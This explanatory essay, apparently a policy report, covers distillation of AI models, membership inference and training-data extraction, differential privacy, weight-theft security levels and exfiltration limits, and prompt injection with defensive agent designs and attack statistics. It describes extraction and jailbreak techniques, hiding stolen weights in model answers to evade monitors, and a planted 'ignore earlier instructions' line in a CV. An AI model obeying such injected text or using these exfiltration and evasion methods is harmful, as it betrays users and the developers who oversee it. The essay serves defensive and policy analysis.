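A customer who pays full price for an API and then trains a competing model on the answers has broken a contract, but the developer still has its model and has been paid. OpenAI's terms assign customers its rights in the output but forbid them to use it to develop competing models. US trade secret law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a lab that signs up under false names is in a weaker legal position than one that signs up openly. A lab that uses stolen credit cards or API keys is involved in theft in the ordinary sense, though the immediate victims are the owners of the cards and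 keys.

A researcher who publishes 50,000 of a model's answers to study its mistakes hasn't stolen anything either. Another company that trains on those answers may never have agreed to the developer's terms. SenseTime's purchases are a similar but less clear case. Resellers had logged their users' conversations with Claude and sold them, often without the users' knowledge, so the users arguably have the clearest complaint.

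A student model that matches only one of its teacher's skills, such as sorting invoices, can't replace the teacher, so calling it a stolen model would be an exaggeration. But a student trained on a narrow set of prompts may still gain broader skills. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilled reasoning could help a model with biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. It also warns that the teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student, which is a better reason for public concern than the developer's loss.

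If training on someone else's work without permission were theft, many American developers would be guilty of it too. Anthropic settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion in September 2025 with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that the American lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 has public weights, so the lab didn't need fake accounts. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more accurate term for the practice than "theft", and "fraud" is more accurate for the use of false identities.

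The US government has so far mostly issued warnings. A White House memorandum of April 2026 promised to help companies defend themselves and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously that month, but *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to enact it in mid-November. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a plan in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration dropped the plan to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. By October, no company had been put on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, two House committee chairmen proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems,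 partly because of distillation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

### Was this record in the training data?

The fact that a person's record was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that person's diagnosis.

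Models tend to be more confident on records they trained on, but confidence alone is a poor test of whether a record was in the training data, because any model will be confident about an easy record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) compared the target model with reference models trained on similar data, some including the record and some not. For example, models trained without the record might usually give the right answer a probability of about 0.88, which is 2.0 on the ln(p/(1 − p)) scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale. If the target model gives it 0.97, or 3.5, it is three standard deviations above what we would expect from a model trained without the record, and only about one in 740 such models would score that high.

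They also argued that researchers should judge such attacks by how many members they identify at a very low false-positive rate. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 letters were in the training data, an attack that finds half the members and wrongly flags 10% of the other letters produces 500 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 5% of its flags are correct. A second attack that finds only 5% of the members but wrongly flags 0.01% of the other letters produces 50 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so about 83% are correct. An attacker could therefore rely on a flag only from the second attack, even though its accuracy averaged over members and non-members is 52.5%, compared with 70% for the first attack and 50% for random guessing.

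Several apparently successful tests on LLMs turned out not to measure membership, often because researchers had taken members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple methods, such as looking at the dates in the text, could beat the published attacks on such data without consulting the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) drew members and non-members from the same source in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most attacks barely beat guessing. Large models usually see each document only once or a few times, so a single document has little effect on the model.

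Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues later showed that membership inference can work against language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), they trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, however, their attack scored a random member of the training data above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Few attackers could afford to train the reference models needed for even this result.

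This matters for authors who want to prove that a company trained a model on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued that a membership test can't prove it, because nobody outside the company can train the same model without the work to measure how often the test gives a false alarm. They suggested that authors plant evidence in advance by generating 1,000 random strings, publishing one with the work and keeping the rest secret. If a model later assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of that happening by coincidence is one in 1,000.

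### Making a model repeat its training data

Training-data extraction gives firmer evidence than a membership score, because a long, distinctive passage is very unlikely to appear word for word by chance. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, picked 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that more than 600 came from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Larger models memorise more, and models are especially likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data.

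Fine-tuning a model to behave as an assistant hides much of this memorisation without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, mainly by asking it to repeat a single word forever until it produced other text. OpenAI has since blocked that request. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. They got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel without bypassing any safeguards, and a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce about 96% of a book. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. A famous novel appears all over the web, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would reproduce a letter that appeared once. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own correspondence has more reason to worry, because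 it will probably train on a small set of letters several times.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means the results look nearly the same with or without the record, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that bound fails.

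With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e, or about 2.72, times as likely with the record as without it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data (odds of 1 to 1) can become at most about 73% sure (odds of 2.72 to 1) after seeing the model. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only 2.7%. A membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. These limits hold however many queries the attacker makes, and even if the attacker has the weights. But the protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the attacker who started at 50% could in principle become 99.97% sure.

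The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to cap how far each training example can move the weights and then add random noise, which makes the model less capable. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has an ε of 2 and a tiny δ, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a text was in the training data could become about 88% sure. Google said the model's abilities were similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers one stretch of 1,024 tokens at a time, so it is weaker for a secret that appears in many documents.

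Differential privacy does not prevent distillation, because a student model can learn a skill from a teacher model that has not memorised any individual's data. A developer that wants to protect its investment has to control queries, answers and accounts instead.

### Limits on queries, answers and accounts

Rate limits work well against a lone attacker who needs a million answers, but badly against a network of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A busy programmer's coding agent might well send as many. Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

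Restricting outputs is more promising. Claude's API returns its reasoning in encrypted form, but distillers found that they could get Claude to print it by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer models reject a request if the text before the encrypted reasoning has changed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that this cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%. That figure covers only reasoning, not ordinary answers, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that it comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last. One lab had already tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting reasoning, found a few that worked and used those on a large scale.

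The safeguards also cause problems for honest customers. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edits earlier messages for legitimate reasons, and since September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but even that rate produces many false positives on a busy service. The three US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That seems riskier than blocking, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

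A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text, for instance by slightly favouring certain tokens. It can help to prove that distillation took place, though it can't prevent it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. A distiller can weaken those traces by having another model reword the text first.

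Account checks raise the distiller's costs, but Uren doubts they can do much more. Resellers in China offer access to Claude at discounts of as much as 70 to 90%, and their customers include students and hobbyists as well as AI labs. When fake documents fail an identity check, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass it in person. The resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations, so a lab can buy training data without opening an account.

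## Stealing the weights of a model

A thief who steals a model's weights, whether by intrusion, through an insider or through a supplier, gets the original model rather than the imitation that distillation produces. The copy includes any abilities the developer never offered to customers, and the thief can run it unmonitored, paying only for computing.

The thief can also remove the safeguards, some of which aren't in the weights. A security blog's summary of an Anthropic document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. Fable 5 has more extensive classifiers that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Removing safeguards within the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing, takes some fine-tuning, but this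 is far less work than training a model.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the large cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

A thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Running a frontier model for more than a few users also takes many AI chips and engineers who know how to use them efficiently. The thief doesn't get the training data or the methods used to develop the model, so the stolen copy stays the same while the developer moves on to the next version. A follow-up RAND study covers how to protect those methods, which RAND considers harder to guard than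 weights because the knowledge is spread more widely.

Frontier model weights have leaked at least once, and arguably twice, according to Nevo and colleagues. The cases involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had given its weights to outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

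### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched for real cases of each kind of attack. They kept an attack route on their list if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that remain secret.

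The team catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. With the experts' help, the team scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then worked out what a company would need to stop each class.

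| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with few copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person |
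| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; supervised access for everyone |

A company can reach SL2 mostly by doing consistently what well-run companies already do. At SL3, it has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows about flaws that nobody has reported. SL4 requires it to stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and to use confidential computing, in which the chip protects data in use even from the machine's administrators. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

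RAND defines its first four security levels as "likely" to thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, but says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve.

The levels rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Evidence is unlikely to settle these disputes soon, because successful state operations rarely become public. The levels are therefore more useful for making a company specify which attackers it intends to stop than for proving that it would stop them.

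### Which levels developers meet or aim for

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outside estimate, not an audit. Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, has a similar name but covers less. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insider threats, whereas Anthropic has since May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has recruited or compromised from ASL-3. The August risk report also puts state attackers with new and complex exploits out of scope, and acknowledges that no frontier developer can reliably stop them.

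OpenAI says its security programme is designed for threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", in a statement reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). This is a description of the programme's aims, and a company that plans for state attackers may still be unable to keep them out.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for developers whose models could replace scarce weapons experts or fully automate AI research. But Anthropic won't commit to this unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks it might fall behind competitors that don't accept the same burdens, and that this would be bad for safety.

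Work on SL5 has moved from describing the level to planning for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people from AI labs, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. In May 2025 one of its leaders said in a talk, *Security* (2025), that the group aimed to make SL5 an option for American labs within three years. A year later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of requirements. It starts with what takes longest, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. This order is sensible because rebuilding a data centre takes much longer than changing a company's login rules.

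The three-year target looks optimistic. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity would be lost, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not given physical security the same attention.

### Limits on outgoing data

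The size of a frontier model gives defenders an advantage they don't have when protecting passwords or design notes. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. A thief who has broken into the server and can send out 10 megabits a second needs about nine days to copy them all. If the company caps outgoing data at 1 megabit a second, copying takes about 93 days.

The extra time gives the company more chances to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this with a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 2% daily chance of detection, the nine-day theft succeeds 83% of the time and the 93-day theft 15%.

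Compression weakens the cap. A company's compressed model must still run quickly, but a thief can compress much further and repair the damage later by fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, and after fine-tuning it had lost little accuracy on a general knowledge test. The table applies the same 1.15 bits per weight to the trillion-weight model. The last column assumes that the thief also finds four channels, each with its own cap.

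| Cap per channel | Uncompressed | Compressed | Compressed, four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days | 3 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 133 days | 33 days |

If a thief sends a model's weights out at 1 megabit a second and faces a 2% chance of detection each day, compressing the weights raises the chance of success from 15% to 76%. A company should therefore cap the total amount of data leaving its system, not just the amount leaving through each connection.

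It is uncertain whether a frontier model would remain capable after such compression. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored only 48.5% on the same test at 1.52 bits per weight, though it had much less fine-tuning to restore its performance. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a thief might shrink a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the compressed model's abilities.

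The cap also has to be high enough for customer traffic. At about four bytes per token, a cluster producing 100,000 tokens a second needs 3.2 megabits a second for text alone, and images or speech need far more. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Their value probably depends on the service, since a research cluster that doesn't serve the public can have a much tighter cap than a busy chatbot.

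*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a server send a message only in reply to a request. A thief could still hide pieces of the weights in a model's answers to accounts the thief controls. A company can look for this by checking whether the answers came from the model, and Anthropic has a prototype that runs this check on its live service.

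Such checks can't close the channel completely, because the server still has to send responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks went unnoticed for 250 responses when they leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the compressed trillion-weight model would take about 38 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Checking responses is therefore much better at protecting weights than at protecting small secrets, including keys that might unlock the weights.

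None of this stops an insider with physical access, because a terabyte fits on a memory card. Brown and colleagues favour watermarking the weights with a hidden pattern that helps a developer trace a stolen copy. Watermarking takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps after the theft.

### Breaches that did not reach the weights

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights.

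Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. An unnamed US official inferred that if a new company could do this, Chinese hackers would have little difficulty. That worry is fair for the business systems, but Cathedral didn't demonstrate a route from them to the weights. The incident doesn't rule one out either, since Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Internal messages might help a later attacker work out whom to target.

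An OpenAI engineer was arrested the same month over suspected eavesdropping. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI found no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

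A recording of executives could reveal research plans or security weaknesses, but it can't contain a trillion weights. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024) reports that in 2023 a hacker similarly read OpenAI employees' discussions of the company's technology but didn't get into the systems where it builds its models.

Unauthorised use of a model is also different from theft of its weights, because a developer can cut off access but can't disable a stolen copy. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to the summary of the August risk report. They could send requests to the model but had no copy of it, so their use ended when Anthropic cancelled the key.

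### Are weights a national-security asset?

Concern about stolen weights begins with the claim that the best models give whoever controls them a real military, intelligence or hacking advantage. Some direct evidence supports the claim about hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, removing safeguards and allowing internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets online, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The US government evidently accepts the claim of an advantage. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, though the department did not define its security concerns.

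The argument also assumes that a thief needs only the weights to gain this advantage. That is mostly true of a state with large data centres, but a criminal group might struggle to run the model on a useful scale. The argument further assumes that states are willing and able to steal the weights, which few security specialists doubt, and that a rival couldn't soon get an equally good model another way. If all of this is true, a theft harms people well beyond the company, and the company's commercial interests alone won't lead it to spend enough on security.

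The assumption about rivals is the weakest. Open-weight models tend to follow the leading closed ones within months, and the blogger who summarised Anthropic's risk report thinks one of them, GLM 5.3, is already as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model might be one that a rival state trains in secret, which guarding American weights would not prevent. Even so, a few months could matter a great deal in a conflict, or if models begin to speed up AI research. A thief might also steal an unreleased model, which would give a longer lead. The objection therefore weakens the case for protecting older models much more than the case for protecting the newest one.

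Secrecy also hinders research. Outsiders who can only send queries can't examine a model's internal workings or test it against attackers who know its weights. They can't easily check how well the weights are protected either. Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on its weights, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Giving selected evaluators access inside the company helps, but is a poor substitute for letting any competent researcher study the model.

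SL5 may also be unaffordable without state help. RAND expected that it would probably need assistance from the national security community, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national programme to achieve it. Even smaller improvements are expensive. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. If the public benefits most from the highest level of protection, there is a good case for funding part of it with public money, though the government would probably want more control over the models in return.

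### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and for the hardware that holds them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also agree to track where unreleased weights are, encrypt them and restrict access. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is a partial concession to the objection about open-weight models.

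California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply even if its framework states that it doesn't cover attacks by states. New York law also requires a published framework, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

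The rules on reporting a theft differ more. Signatories of the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights. SB 53 makes weight theft reportable only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell California if a foreign state stole its model and used it only for spying. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal framework that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

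## Prompt injection and the permissions of AI agents

Even if a model's weights are secure, an attacker can misdirect it through prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to check whether each CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow it.

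This is indirect injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system will later read. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's discount rules. Indirect injection is the greater danger for a company whose assistant reads email, since anyone who knows an employee's address can try it.

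Jailbreaking has a different aim from prompt injection, although the wording of an attack may be similar. The jailbreaker is usually the user, who wants something the developer has forbidden. In the CV example, the user is the recruiter, who is the victim of the attack. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't protect the recruiter, because approving a CV is an ordinary task.

### The NCSC's case against the SQL comparison

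Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that makes a database run a website visitor's text as a command. A website can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database treats the text only as data.

David C argues that prompt injection is a different kind of problem, though he finds that many specialists in web security assume it is the same. The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the LLM as one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. A database handles commands and values differently, but nothing inside an LLM enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, mark which part of the prompt is data, or scan for attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out, because they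 impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't have. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C concludes that developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they can fix SQL injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger can't open a company's files, but the company's assistant can, and the stranger can write to the assistant. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. An LLM can't do this reliably, because it has only the text to judge by and the attacker wrote some of it.

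The argument is sound about guarantees, but it doesn't show that successful attacks must stay common. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) agrees that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The argument also doesn't rule out building a model with a real internal boundary, and David C limits his premise to current LLMs. The history of evasion is discouraging, though. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that adversarial images remain unsolved after more than a decade of research.

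The SQL comparison is also less misleading than the article's title suggests. Websites became safer when programmers changed how the surrounding software handled text instead of trying to recognise dangerous input. David C recommends a similar approach for LLMs, using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and aligns his advice with ETSI's baseline security requirements. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM processing someone's information should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then search the company's files. However, losing its privileges whenever it reads outside mail makes an assistant much less useful, whereas parameterised queries take almost nothing away from a website.

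### Designs that keep planted text from choosing actions

The most reliable defences assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit the consequences. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies their shared idea, that the agent makes no decisions based on untrusted data.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. An ordinary agent reads the calendar before deciding what to do next, so anyone who can send her a calendar invitation can plant an instruction to send the schedule, or something more valuable, to another address. In a design called plan-then-execute, the LLM plans its actions before it reads the calendar. In this case, the plan is to read today's calendar and then email the boss. Ordinary software carries out the plan and blocks any other action. The invitation can no longer add a step, but it can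 still change the contents of the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich extended this approach in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. One LLM receives the employee's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. When the program needs to process untrusted text, it calls a second LLM that has no access to tools. The first LLM never receives the result and refers to it only by a label, so nothing in the calendar can influence the program it writes. CaMeL also tracks where data came from and who may receive it, and checks this against security rules before a tool uses the data.

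Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, describe six such designs.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through planted data, which the LLM doesn't read |
| Plan-then-execute | The LLM fixes its actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of those actions |
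| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get the planted document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One LLM plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the reading LLM produces |
| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | The LLM writes a program before any untrusted data comes in | Corrupt text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the LLM writes its answer | Influence the lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

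Most of these designs guarantee which actions the agent takes, but not that the content of those actions can be trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. Sending a reply is part of the plan, but the attacker's email could still make the assistant gather extra information and hide it in the reply.

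How much usefulness an agent loses under these designs depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it can't see the results of a query, it can't tell whether they answer the question or whether it should try another query. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) argues that such designs suit only a very limited set of tasks. It instead proposes a model that removes suspected injections from the data, which preserves more usefulness but gives up the guarantee.

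Measurements of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. *AgentSys* (2026) compares defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks without attacks, and attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time. CaMeL stopped every attack but more than halved the share of tasks completed, to below 32%. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and *AgentSys* was promoting a rival design. Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, reported a much smaller loss on AgentDojo, from 84% of tasks completed without a defence to 77% with CaMeL. A stronger model is probably better at writing a complete plan in advance, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

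Even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, attackers could still mislead it, because it relies on facts that its own software supplies, such as who sent an email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can write text that a model mistakes for such facts. The agent then continues the user's task using false information. Against the leading agent defences tested, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and falsified data up to 50% of the time. The NCSC's account, which is mostly about instructions and data, is therefore too narrow. Designers also have to separate data that an attacker could have written from data that the agent can trust.

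### How often attacks succeed

Test results can be badly misleading if the attackers in the test don't adapt to the defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could easily bypass published defences that had reported stopping every attack, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Dziemian and colleagues avoided this problem by inviting the public to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, and AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models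 were only slightly more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker would rarely have. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent, as a real attacker sometimes could.

Gray Swan also tests newer models with successful attacks from its competitions. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, averaged across scenarios. The July figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, which Schneier quotes, and the September figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models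 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published in 2026 by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan, December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan, December |
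| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two quite different scores, perhaps because the set of attacks or the model's settings changed. The gap between 2.0% and 2.5% therefore means little, but the gap between the best closed models and the two open-weight models at the bottom is far too large for such changes to explain.

The ranking of models can depend on who designs the attacks. OpenAI's own indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time and against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Gray Swan's attacks in July succeeded against Luna 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, a much higher rate than against Sol. OpenAI had trained these models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also used to test them, so its results may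 not hold for other attacks. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's indirect test.

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

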